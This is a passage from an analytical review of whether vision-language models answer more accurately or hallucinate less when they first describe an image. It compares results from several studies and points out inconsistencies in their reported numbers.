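Prompting in two turns raised GPT-4V's text score from 75.25% to 79.50%, a gain of 17 examples. When both models analysed the captions first, GPT-4 came within five examples of GPT-4V without seeing the picture. It could do this because the first turn asked for a description relevant to the question, which contained both captions, so GPT-4V only had to describe what distinguished them. Once the text states that the beans are still whole, a model can choose the caption from the text alone. Osaka and colleagues' counting test, which used a list of objects, gave a similar result.

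When GPT-4 had to answer straight away, it scored about 7 points lower than GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is still hard to put every relevant detail of a picture into words. Another possible reason for GPT-4's good results is that GPT-4V chose an answer while describing the picture, and GPT-4 only had to recognise that choice in the text. If so, GPT-4 would also have picked up GPT-4V's mistaken choices.

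Even with the best prompt, GPT-4V got only 7 of 16 examples right about the order of events and 9 of 16 about positions from an object's own point of view, compared with 40 of 47 about colour. The model probably could not work out the order or position in the first place, so asking for it in writing did not help.

### Describing the scene as a graph

*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the free-form description with a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. For a picture of books stacked on a laptop, the graph would list the books, the laptop and the relationship "on". The researchers hoped this would stop models from treating a picture as a set of unrelated objects.

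The method calls the model twice and needs no training. The first prompt contains the picture, the question and a request for a scene graph in JSON. The second contains the picture, the question, the graph and an instruction to use the picture and graph as context. The researchers compared this method with direct answering and with Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" prompt. SEED-Bench is a general multiple-choice test about images.

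| Model | SEED-Bench, direct | Step by step | Scene graph | Winoground group score, direct | Step by step | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2 | 37.6 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| SPHINX | 71.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 43.3 |

Scene-graph prompting scored higher than direct answering in every comparison in the table. The general instruction to think step by step lowered three of the four SEED-Bench scores, InstructBLIP's by more than 10 points, so the content of the steps mattered on that benchmark. On Winoground the general instruction helped every model. GPT-4V gained 7.5 points with it and 9.8 with the scene graph, so most of the larger gain did not need a graph.

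A separate test on SEED-Bench compared the graph with an ordinary caption. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 69.9% without an intermediate step, 70.7% with a caption and 72.1% with a graph. Graphs longer than 256 tokens were no better, and asking for the location of each object lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Mitra and colleagues also report that the method did not help the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 66.3% without the graph and 66.1% with it. This result is unreliable because the averages are inconsistent with the scores listed for seven separate question types. The highest of those scores without the graph is 58.0%, which is below the reported average. Each score also rose by at least 9 points when the model used a graph, yet the average barely changed.

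GPT-4V's direct group score on Winoground was 33.5% here and 39.25% in Wu and colleagues' test. That gap is larger than several of the gains in the table, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful.

The closest thing to a hallucination benchmark in the main results is WHOOPS!, a set of questions about pictures that defy common sense. A model that relies on its language prior will often answer them wrong. The graph raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 47.3 to 61.2 and GPT-4V's from 64.8 to 67.8. Asking the models to think step by step changed both scores by less than a point.

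### General descriptions and descriptions aimed at the question

A model can also describe the image before it receives the question. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Description*, first asked for a detailed account of the objects, scene, colours and positions, and introduced the question only afterwards. They tested three models on 577 questions from MMMU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, and reported a gain of 5.3 points on the hardest questions. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

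| Model | Easy (176 questions), direct → describe first | Medium (269) | Hard (132) | All (577) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72 → 70 | 67 → 60 | 22 → 29 | 161 → 159 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72 → 75 | 72 → 70 | 22 → 29 | 166 → 174 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 → 76 | 70 → 70 | 24 → 31 | 166 → 177 |

The 5.3 points amount to seven questions. Over the whole test, Qwen2-VL-7B got two fewer answers right when it described first, while the other two models got eight and eleven more, or 1.4 and 1.9 points. These differences are small and could be noise. The 72-billion-parameter model also got no more answers right than the 7-billion-parameter one when both answered directly, which is odd and casts some doubt on the test set-up.

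On the easy and medium questions, the researchers found that long descriptions often missed the point of the question. In one case where the description helped, the question asked what was growing on some leaves. Qwen first answered powdery mildew, but after describing "a yellowish-green substance, possibly algae or a fungal growth", it correctly answered algae.

Guo and colleagues also gave Qwen2-VL-7B descriptions written by the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With these, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 173 questions correctly, 14 more than with its own descriptions. This supports the idea that better descriptions lead to better answers, but they assumed that the newer model's descriptions were more accurate and did not check them.

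The alternative is to write descriptions for the question, as Wu and colleagues did. Kao, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *QG-CoC*, developed this for questions about several images at once. Their question-guided chain of captions has three steps:

1. The model splits the question into simpler sub-questions.
2. For each sub-question, it writes a caption of the relevant parts of the images.
3. It answers each sub-question from its caption, then combines the answers.

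They first compared ways of writing captions for three models on two multi-image tests. Including the question in the caption prompt raised accuracy in all six comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The table compares the full chain with direct answers and with plain detailed captions. MuirBench is one of the multi-image tests, and ScienceQA contains school science questions about single images.

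| Model | MuirBench, direct | Plain captions | Guided chain | ScienceQA, direct | Plain captions | Guided chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.2 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Mantis-8B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 |

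Plain captions lowered every model's ScienceQA score, while the guided chain kept it level or raised it. The open models could not reliably follow the long prompts, so the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a stronger model, write the first-stage text for them, which may explain some of their large gains. GPT-4o and Gemini, which wrote their own captions, gained 4.1 and 2.2 points respectively on MuirBench. Gemini gained only 0.4 points on the other multi-image test, MMIU.

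On a group of MMIU tasks that depend on simple visual similarities between pictures, Gemini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 76.8% with the guided chain, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.8% to 93.3%. This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that chains do not help with one-step arithmetic. None of the benchmarks in *Chain-of-Description* or *QG-CoC* measures hallucination.

### Planning before the image is shown

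Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking Before Looking*, did use hallucination tests. They argue that a model that reasons with the picture in view falls back on familiar patterns. In their main example, the question and picture resembled a well-known optical illusion, and a model that reasoned step by step reported the illusion although it was not there. Their method therefore hides the picture at first and works in three calls:

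1. The model receives only the question and writes a plan for what to look for.
2. It receives the picture and the plan, but not the question, and writes down what it finds.
3. It receives the picture, the question and its notes, with an instruction to reconsider the notes before answering.

The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench and on the adversarial split of POPE.

| Model | HallusionBench, direct | Step by step | Plan first | POPE, direct | Step by step | Plan first |
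|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57.4% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 78.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 61.4% | 63.8% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 81.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.7% | 61.1% | 66.4% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

Having the model plan first improved every score, by 4.7 to 7.8 points on HallusionBench but only 0.7 to 2.4 on POPE. Ordinary step-by-step prompting raised HallusionBench scores for three of the four models but lowered POPE scores for three of the four. A question such as "Is there a fork in the image?" requires little planning, and extra reasoning can lead the model to wrongly conclude that there is one.

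The largest gain was on MMVP, a test built from pairs of pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 42.0% to 55.3%, an increase of 13.3 points, which the paper gives as 31.74% because it measures relative to the starting score. Gains on the general SEED-Bench were 3.5 to 9.4 points, about as large as on HallusionBench. The method therefore seems to improve question answering in general rather than reduce hallucination in particular.

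It is less clear that hiding the picture caused the gains. The plan-first method also uses more calls than the step-by-step baseline and ends with an instruction to reconsider. Removing that instruction lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on SEED-Bench by only 0.2 points, so the instruction was not the main cause. But Zheng and colleagues describe no variant that keeps the three calls and shows the picture from the start, which would directly test their explanation.

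When GPT-4o mini followed the plan one step at a time instead of all at once, its HallusionBench score rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, but its SEED-Bench score fell from 67.6% to 62.9%, slightly below its direct score. An open model, Qwen-VL Plus, improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. The researchers attributed the mixed results to its weaker ability to follow long instructions.

### Tests where the steps did not help

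Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, found no gain from describing first on two tests of visual concepts. In Bongard-HOI, the model receives nine labelled photographs. Some fit a hidden concept, such as a person riding a bicycle, and the others show a person and a bicycle in some other relation. The model must then decide whether a new photograph fits the concept. SVRT works the same way, but with abstract computer-drawn shapes and concepts such as "same shape".

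The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4 with images, GPT-4o and an earlier preview, under four conditions:

- **No steps:** the model saw the labelled pictures and classified the new one.
- **Descriptions:** it described each labelled picture as it arrived, and the descriptions stayed in the conversation.
- **Reasoning:** it did not describe the labelled pictures, but the final prompt told it to think carefully about the objects, their relations and the pattern behind the labels.
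- **Both:** it did both.

On Bongard-HOI, the condition without steps did at least as well as any other. On SVRT, the researchers saw no difference between the four conditions. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble perceiving several objects at once, and that reasoning afterwards cannot correct this. In their main SVRT experiment, where the models wrote no steps, both versions of GPT-4 did no better than chance on concepts with six objects.

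The design of the tests may also explain part of the difference from Winoground. A Winoground question names the two things to compare, so the model knows what to describe. In Bongard-HOI and SVRT the model has to discover the concept, and it wrote its descriptions before it could know which details mattered. A description such as "a man with a bicycle beside a road" is true but doesn't help if the concept is riding. The outlines in SVRT are also hard to put into words. In the descriptions condition, the model described the labelled pictures but not the one it had to classify.

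A medical study found a much more favourable result. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, added "Let's think step by step" to questions from Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination, and found that the prompt helped consistently across models. A later version of the paper reports that chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons.

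Those comparisons used only text. Three of the seven Med-HALT tasks ask the model to judge a suggested answer, notice that no option is correct, or spot a nonsensical question. The other four ask it to match research articles with their titles, links or identification numbers. Hallucination here means a wrong answer or a made-up reference, so the result doesn't directly show whether reasoning in steps helps a model describe an image.

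In another part of the paper, physicians reviewed model responses to 20 published hospital cases. The prompt for a diagnosis mentioned images, but Kim and colleagues did not compare responses with and without reasoning steps. The paper also describes an earlier method for writing X-ray reports, which they did not test. It uses a chain of questions about the type of scan, then the organs, then abnormalities and the patient's condition.

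The evidence is mixed even for medical text. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), models trained to reason, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated in 68.7% of responses on average, compared with 64.7% for the others. The paper attributes this partly to false premises that a model writes early and then builds on. But the two groups of models differ in much more than their use of steps, whereas Kim and colleagues compared each model with itself.

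### What a better answer proves about the description

If a model answers more accurately after describing a picture, the extra text helped it on balance. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows somewhat more, because GPT-4 scored 78.75% without the picture, which means that most descriptions contained enough to choose the right caption. Neither result shows that the rest of the description was true.

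In the coffee example, GPT-4V chose the correct answer twice but gave conflicting descriptions of what is apparently the same picture. One response describes whole beans falling from a chute into a container, with a little steam or smoke that may come from roasting. The other describes beans falling into what seems to be a grinder, which is "presumably grinding the beans". Scoring only the answers would give both responses full marks.

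A model can answer most questions correctly even when most of its descriptions contain errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that each description makes eight statements and the answer depends on one of them. If that statement is right 90% of the time and each of the other seven is right 80% of the time, independently, the model will answer about 90% of the questions correctly, but only about 19% of its descriptions (0.9 × 0.8⁷) will be free of errors.

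In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models write a caption or a scene graph before answering questions from several visual reasoning tests. Both kinds of step raised average accuracy for every model. GPT-4o went from 56.8% to 61.6% with a caption and 61.4% with a scene graph. The researchers then graded the intermediate steps by hand from 0 to 3, including steps that were edited or generated pictures. Accuracy rose with how clearly a step expressed the relevant visual logic (a correlation above 0.8) and with how concise it was. The correlation between accuracy and a step's fidelity to the picture was below 0.15 and not statistically significant.

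This does not mean that false descriptions are harmless, because the fidelity grades do not separate omission from invention. A concise step could score low because it left out irrelevant parts of the picture. The grades do suggest that the best description for answering a question may be a poor caption. People who want to know what is in a photograph have usually not asked about one detail, so the general descriptions in *Chain-of-Description* are closer to image description than the targeted ones on Winoground, but they produced much smaller gains.

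A wrong answer is also weak evidence of a wrong description. Kao and colleagues sorted 120 of Gemini 1.5 Flash's errors on MuirBench by cause. The model had misperceived the images in 38 cases and misunderstood the question in 40. In the other 42, it had split the question properly and captioned the images accurately but reasoned to the wrong answer. To find out how much an answer depends on the accuracy of the description, researchers have to change the description and see whether the answer changes. Some who have done this found that a model's own caption can make its answers worse.

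## Experiments that alter the intermediate description

If researchers keep the image and the question fixed and change only the other text that the model receives, any change in accuracy must come from that text. The simplest experiment of this kind compares the model's accuracy with and without its own caption added to the image. Li and Zhang (2026) did this in *GEASS* with four open models: InternVL2-8B, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to write out its reasoning.

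Each model wrote a caption in response to "Describe this image in detail", and the researchers put that caption in the prompt along with the image. On HallusionBench, the reasoning version's accuracy fell from 61.19% to 51.31%. The accuracy of InternVL3-8B, the only other model they ran on that benchmark, fell from 66.71% to 59.88%. Describing first had raised scores on Winoground, where the prompt asked for details relevant to the question rather than a general caption like the ones used here.

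### Whole scenes and small objects

Li and Zhang suspected that the same caption could help with one question and hinder the answer to another. They wrote two questions about each of 425 COCO photographs. The global question concerns the whole scene, such as its main object, layout or a count. The detail question concerns one small object away from the centre, and these objects cover 2.1% of the picture on average. For one photograph, the global question is whether a giraffe is feeding from the tree, and the detail question is whether a second giraffe is lying in the lower-left corner. Because both questions share a picture and a caption, any difference in the caption's effect must come from the question.

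The table gives the reasoning version's accuracy. Every added text was 56 tokens long.

| Text beside the image | Global questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Neutral filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Caption of another image | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| The model's caption, words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| The model's caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

Only the real caption helped with global questions, and it did by far the most harm on detail questions. Irrelevant text lowered scores on the detail questions by 1.6 to 2.7 points, so a small part of the harm may come from length alone.

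The model answered 289 detail questions correctly from the image alone, but got about 60 of them wrong when it was also given the caption. The totals imply that the caption corrected about 20 of its wrong answers. The other three models lost 14% to 18% of their correct answers to detail questions in the same way.

### Attention and what the caption leaves out

To explain the losses, the researchers measured attention at the token that gives the answer. When they added the caption, the image's share of attention in Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 58.0% to 43.5%, and the caption received 26.1%. InternVL2-8B showed a similar shift. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of image attention that went to the object in the question also dropped, by 4.5 points for global questions and 16.9 points for detail questions.

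Li and Zhang then changed the attention weights directly to test whether this shift caused the errors. They divided every weight on the caption by a number $\gamma$ and rescaled all the weights to sum to one again. With the figures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, $\gamma = 2$ halves the caption's share of attention from 26.1% to about 13%, and rescaling then raises the image's share to 50%. As $\gamma$ grows, the image's share approaches 58.9%, about the same as without a caption.

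Accuracy on detail questions rose steadily with $\gamma$. At the best setting, it averaged 72.5% across the four models, compared with 63.2% for the unmodified caption and 70.8% for no caption. The researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, so 72.5% is an upper limit. Accuracy on global questions stayed at about 70%, which is a little surprising because weakening the caption should also make it less helpful.

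This is good evidence that attention to the caption causes the errors, but the mechanism is unclear because the intervention weakens the caption's influence and strengthens the image's at the same time. The caption's text may mislead the model, or the model may attend too little to a small object in the image.

Whether the caption mentioned the thing in question best predicted the direction of the effect. Li and Zhang call a caption that does so "covering". The second and third columns below are for the reasoning version.

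| Question and caption | Number of questions | Change in accuracy | Change across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, mentioned | 359 | +5.9 | +5.9 to +7.4 |
| Global, omitted | 66 | −6.9 | −4.8 to −6.9 |
| Detail, mentioned | 105 | +5.4 | +5.4 to +6.9 |
| Detail, omitted | 320 | −14.5 | −10.0 to −14.5 |

A caption that mentioned the object helped about equally whether the object was large or small. Captions hurt detail questions on average because they mentioned only a quarter of the small objects. With the reasoning version, scores rose 5.4 points for the 105 small objects that captions mentioned and fell 14.5 points for the 320 they missed. The overall change is (105 × 5.4 − 320 × 14.5) / 425, or −9.6 points, which matches the fall from 68.0% to 58.4%. By the same arithmetic, captions would have to mention about 73% of the small objects to stop lowering the average score.

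A longer caption might get closer to that figure. In CapProbe, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions averaged 409 tokens, about seven times the length of the captions here. Li and Zhang did not vary the length of a real caption, so it is unknown how far extra detail would reduce the harm.

The results on POPE suggest how an accurate caption can mislead. In all 12 combinations of model and image source, adding a caption reduced the share of present objects that the models confirmed, by 1.8 to 4.0 points. Overall accuracy changed much less, by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so wrong "yes" answers must have become rarer. The models seem to have treated an object missing from the caption as missing from the image. An intermediate description may therefore reduce inventions while increasing omissions. However, the POPE table contains an impossible entry. It lists InternVL3-8B as confirming 80.0% of the present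 objects in COCO with an accuracy of 90.7%, but half the questions concern present objects, so its accuracy could not exceed 90.0%.

### How GEASS limits the caption's influence

The researchers propose a remedy called GEASS (Gated Evidence-Adaptive Selective Caption Trust), which needs no training or access to attention weights. The model writes one caption per image, then processes each question twice, once with the image alone and once with the image and the caption. Each pass gives every possible answer a raw score, and GEASS mixes the two sets of scores in four steps.

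1. **Confidence gate.** Let $c$ be the probability of the most likely answer from the image alone. The gate is $\sigma(-10(c - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate is nearly closed when the model is confident and opens as confidence falls.
2. **Information gain.** Entropy, written $H$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. The gain is the share of entropy that the caption removes, $r = (H_{\text{image}} - H_{\text{caption}}) / H_{\text{image}}$. If the caption turns a 50–50 choice into 90–10, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and $r$ is 0.53.
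3. **Override guard.** The caption's weight is $\sigma(5r - 2(1-a)c)$, where $a$ is 1 if both passes favour the same answer and 0 if they differ. When they differ, the caption gets a weight above one half only if $r$ exceeds $0.4c$. Overturning a confident answer therefore takes a larger gain than overturning a doubtful one.
4. **Mixing.** The final score of each answer is $s_{\text{image}} + \text{gate} \times \text{weight} \times (s_{\text{caption}} - s_{\text{image}})$.

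Li and Zhang give four example questions. The gate and weight below follow from their formulas.

| Question | $c$ | $r$ | Passes agree? | Gate | Weight | Caption's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, omitted | 0.85 | 0.02 | No | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Detail, omitted | 0.62 | 0.15 | No | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Global, mentioned | 0.42 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Global, mentioned | 0.38 | 0.40 | No | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

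On the paired questions, GEASS kept nearly all of the caption's benefit for global questions (69.9%, compared with 65.4% without a caption) and brought detail questions back to 71.2%. On HallusionBench, it raised the reasoning version's score from 61.19% to 64.77% and InternVL3-8B's from 66.71% to 68.87%, both about 1.6 points higher than with visual contrastive decoding. On POPE, it gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points over the image alone. Answering a question with GEASS takes about 2.3 times as much computation as answering it normally, partly because of the caption, which later questions about the same image can reuse.

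Removing the information gain hurt most on HallusionBench, where accuracy fell to 60.84%, slightly below the score without a caption. Removing the gate hurt most on POPE. The researchers chose the four constants that worked best on these same benchmarks, so part of the small improvement may come from that choice.

A larger concern is that the information gain measures how sure the caption makes the model, whether or not the caption is true. In the example of the rucksack under the café table, suppose that the model gives "rucksack" 55% and "dog" 45% from the image alone (these numbers are invented). Its caption mentions a sleeping dog, which raises "dog" to 90%. The gate is then 0.38 and the weight 0.82, and the final answer is "dog" with a probability of about 63%. Li and Zhang acknowledge that their method assumes that captions omit things far more often than they invent them.

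### Captions that are false on purpose

GEASS deals mostly with captions that leave something out. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested captions that contradict the image. They used five benchmarks of simple visual skills such as counting and judging positions. For most questions, a program turned a randomly chosen wrong option into a sentence such as "This is an image with five chairs" and placed it before the question. They tested four commercial models and five open models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about images.

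A false caption substantially reduced the open models' accuracy, while a caption containing the right answer greatly increased it. The uninformative caption "This is an image." changed it very little, so the models responded to the caption's content, not just to the presence of extra text. Adding a remark that the caption might be wrong recovered part of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but it also reduced the gain from a true one. This suggests that the models adjusted to the stated confidence without checking the caption against the image.

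Zhao and colleagues found two patterns in the open models' written reasoning, and the same model could show either. Most correct answers came from responses that never mentioned the caption ("caption neglect"). In one example, the caption placed an orange cat lower than a white boat, and the model described the cat on its bench and the boat on the water as if it had received no caption. Most wrong answers came from responses that adopted the caption completely ("caption anchoring"). Very few responses weighed the caption against the picture.

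The commercial models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy and often noted the contradiction. Some then resolved it badly, for example by calling a cooler a "bucket" to fit the caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust of the four.

A confidence gate like the one in GEASS would probably stop only some false captions. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's certainty without the caption, measured by entropy, predicted which answers would survive a false caption. Certainty was a weak predictor, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.71 across the five open models (guessing scores 0.5).

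The researchers also tried a task with no answer options, in which the model draws a box around a described object. They added a sentence pointing to the wrong side, such as "This image features an object on the left side of the image" when the target was on the right. Such a sentence need not be false, since most photographs have some object on the left. The overlap between the model's box and the correct one fell by 6% for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by 52% for Video-R1, one of the models trained from it.

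The position of the text may also matter. A describe-first prompt puts the description in the model's own reply, whereas the false captions were in the user's message. In the box-drawing test, the researchers also inserted the wrong side at the start of the model's own reasoning. VLAA-Thinker lost 22% of its overlap this way, compared with 6% from the caption, and SpaceR lost 80%, compared with 39%. But Video-R1 lost less from the inserted text (19%) than from the caption, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

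Longer and more persuasive texts also do harm. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) used misinformation written in several persuasive styles and reports an average drop in performance of more than 48.2% after a single round. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a test closer to describe-first prompting, in which ChatGPT wrote a detailed description around one false fact and the researchers placed it in the conversation before the question.

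Training can reduce the accuracy lost to false captions. When Zhao and colleagues mixed true and false captions into reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy with false captions came close to its ordinary accuracy. They included true captions so that the model would not learn to distrust every caption.

### Hallucinated captions that helped

In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They generated several captions of each image from the same prompt and had three automatic checkers vote on whether each caption was faithful or hallucinated. They then gave a model the image with either a faithful or a hallucinated caption and asked a yes-or-no question. The table shows how many points higher accuracy was with hallucinated captions than with faithful ones.

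| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday photographs (GQA) | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Whether a robot's grasp will succeed (Dex-Net) | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Malignant or benign skin lesions (ISIC) | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Early or late blight on tomato leaves (PlantVillage) | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

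The large gains come from the two diagnostic tasks. On everyday photographs, which are the closest to ordinary image description, the average difference is almost zero.

The definition of hallucination probably explains much of this. He and colleagues count any speculative or unverifiable content as hallucination, so a caption that goes beyond visible colours and shapes to suggest a disease can be labelled hallucinated, and such a caption contains a guess at the answer. In one skin example, the faithful caption mentioned asymmetry and irregular borders, and the model wrongly answered "malignant". The hallucinated caption added a sign of blood vessels that suggested a harmless growth, and the model answered correctly. The checkers also agreed with human labels on only about 84% of captions, so some of the "hallucinated" captions may have been true.

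To test whether the invented words mattered, the researchers masked them in the cases that the model got right only with the hallucinated caption. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 70% on tomato leaves and 38% on skin lesions. Some fall was inevitable because they had selected cases the model got right, but the size of the drop on skin lesions suggests that the model was relying on the masked words.

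He and colleagues also varied how much hallucination the captions contained. Accuracy rose with moderate amounts and fell with heavy ones. The effect also depends on other settings. The main results use a sampling temperature (which controls randomness in the writing) of 0.6 and a limit of 256 tokens, the settings that gave the largest gains on all three image tasks in the published comparison. Across the 18 other combinations of task and setting, hallucinated captions did better in 12 and worse in 6. The effect did not change steadily with model size. The difference was −6.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, +9.4 with 32 billion and −4.9 with 72 billion.

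The tables do not report accuracy for the image without a caption. GPT-4o scored 63.9% on skin lesions with faithful captions and 75.6% with hallucinated ones. If it would have scored 76% from the image alone, then hallucinated captions had no effect and faithful captions lowered accuracy, as one would expect from Li and Zhang's results when captions omit the decisive sign. If it would have scored 64%, then hallucinated captions improved accuracy.

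The findings conflict less than they seem to. *GEASS* compares a caption with no caption, Zhao and colleagues compare a sentence chosen to be wrong with no caption, and *HIVE* compares two kinds of caption. In all three, text that bears on the question pulls the answer towards what the text implies, which helps or hurts depending on whether the text is right. A speculative caption can help if its guess is usually better than the answer the model would otherwise give. Li and Zhang add that accurate text can do harm if it doesn't mention the thing in question.

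*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) proposes a rule that could explain why the same model sometimes follows a caption and sometimes ignores it. Under this rule, a model multiplies the evidence from the image and from the text by a fixed weight for each source, then combines the two. In an invented example, the weight is 1 for the image and 0.7 for the text, and a flat statement such as "five chairs" counts as 3 units of evidence, or 2.1 after weighting. If the chairs are plainly visible and the image supplies 4 units, the model follows the image. If they are small and half hidden and the image supplies 1 unit, the model follows the text, even though it gives images more weight. The paper fits the weights to each model's behaviour, so the rule does not explain why models differ.

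### From answers to descriptions

All of these experiments score answers to a question, whereas a description could include any visible object, even the small ones that the first caption left out. The coverage result probably carries over to description, so that a first draft that omits small objects will tend to produce a final description that omits them too, but Li and Zhang did not test this.

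Their remedy is harder to transfer. It can run at every token, but they leave testing it on free text to future work. In a description, the most likely next word often has a low probability because many words would do equally well, so the gate would open for reasons unrelated to how clearly the model sees the object.

There is more direct evidence that a false statement influences the text that follows it. Peng and colleagues found that correcting either the second or the third sentence of a caption reduced later hallucinations. Feng and colleagues traced the wrong count of people in their example to words such as "several" earlier in the caption.

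Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested how false text affects full descriptions. They asked eight models to describe charts from scientific papers, with two or three plausible false claims added to each chart's caption. GPT-4o scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against expert-written ones. On the same 100 charts, every model scored higher with the altered caption than with no caption, by between 0.8 points (Qwen3-VL-235B) and 10.0 points (Gemma 3 27B), so the true parts of the caption raised scores more than the false claims lowered them.

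That average can hide the false claims. Phi-4 Multimodal gained 2.2 points with the doctored captions, but its resistance score was only 0.05, on a scale where 0 means accepting every false claim and 1 means rejecting them all. A step-by-step prompt could raise a description's overall score even if the model copies invented details from the first step into the last. These captions came from outside the model, though, and a model's own draft may contain fewer true details that it would otherwise miss.

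Models may also be easier to mislead when they describe an image than when they answer questions about it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, left the text unchanged and added a vector representing an object, such as a dog, to a model's internal activations. The object then appeared in up to 87% of captions for photographs whose labels did not include it, while answers to yes-or-no questions changed much less. This intervention is artificial and powerful, but if false text has a similar effect, question-answering tests will underestimate how often an early mistake ends up in a caption.

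## Comparisons of reasoning-trained models with their base models

A reasoning-trained model has different weights from its base model, so it may process an image differently even before it starts its chain of thought. Most published comparisons use Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that many teams retrained in 2025 with methods like those behind DeepSeek-R1.

### Lower scores on perception questions

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with their base models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The five benchmarks, which include MMVP and MMHal-Bench, mostly test visual perception. Every reasoning-trained model did worse overall than its base model.

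Some teams trained their models with reinforcement learning alone, while others fine-tuned them on written examples of reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by the models trained with reinforcement learning alone and then those trained with both methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitating written examples teaches a rigid style of reasoning that interferes with visual perception.

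In their example, the models see a photograph of someone pulling on shoelaces and must say whether the shoe is tied. Ocean-R1, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote that the laces were still being pulled and correctly answered "untied". OpenVLThinker, which had both kinds of training, also wrote that the person was tying the laces, but inferred that the shoe was already tied. The two models described the same action, so OpenVLThinker's mistake was in its inference. A test that counts every wrong answer to a perception question as a hallucination will include errors like this one.

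The researchers then built RH-Bench from existing benchmarks, with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions, such as mathematical problems with diagrams. Some questions are multiple-choice and others are open, with GPT-4o grading the open answers. The table below gives results for nine retrained models. The base models' scores appear only in the paper's charts. The last column is explained further on.

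| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Chain length, tokens | Reasoning accuracy | Chain length, tokens | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | Reinforcement only | 48.7% | 121.9 | 43.8% | 391.8 | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | Both | 50.6% | 133.7 | 42.5% | 472.6 | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | Reinforcement only | 52.8% | 131.2 | 45.6% | 414.5 | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Both | 55.7% | 162.9 | 44.2% | 457.3 | 0.46 |
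| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement only | 63.3% | 110.4 | 50.4% | 435.4 | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Both | 59.2% | 187.7 | 48.9% | 460.1 | 0.54 |
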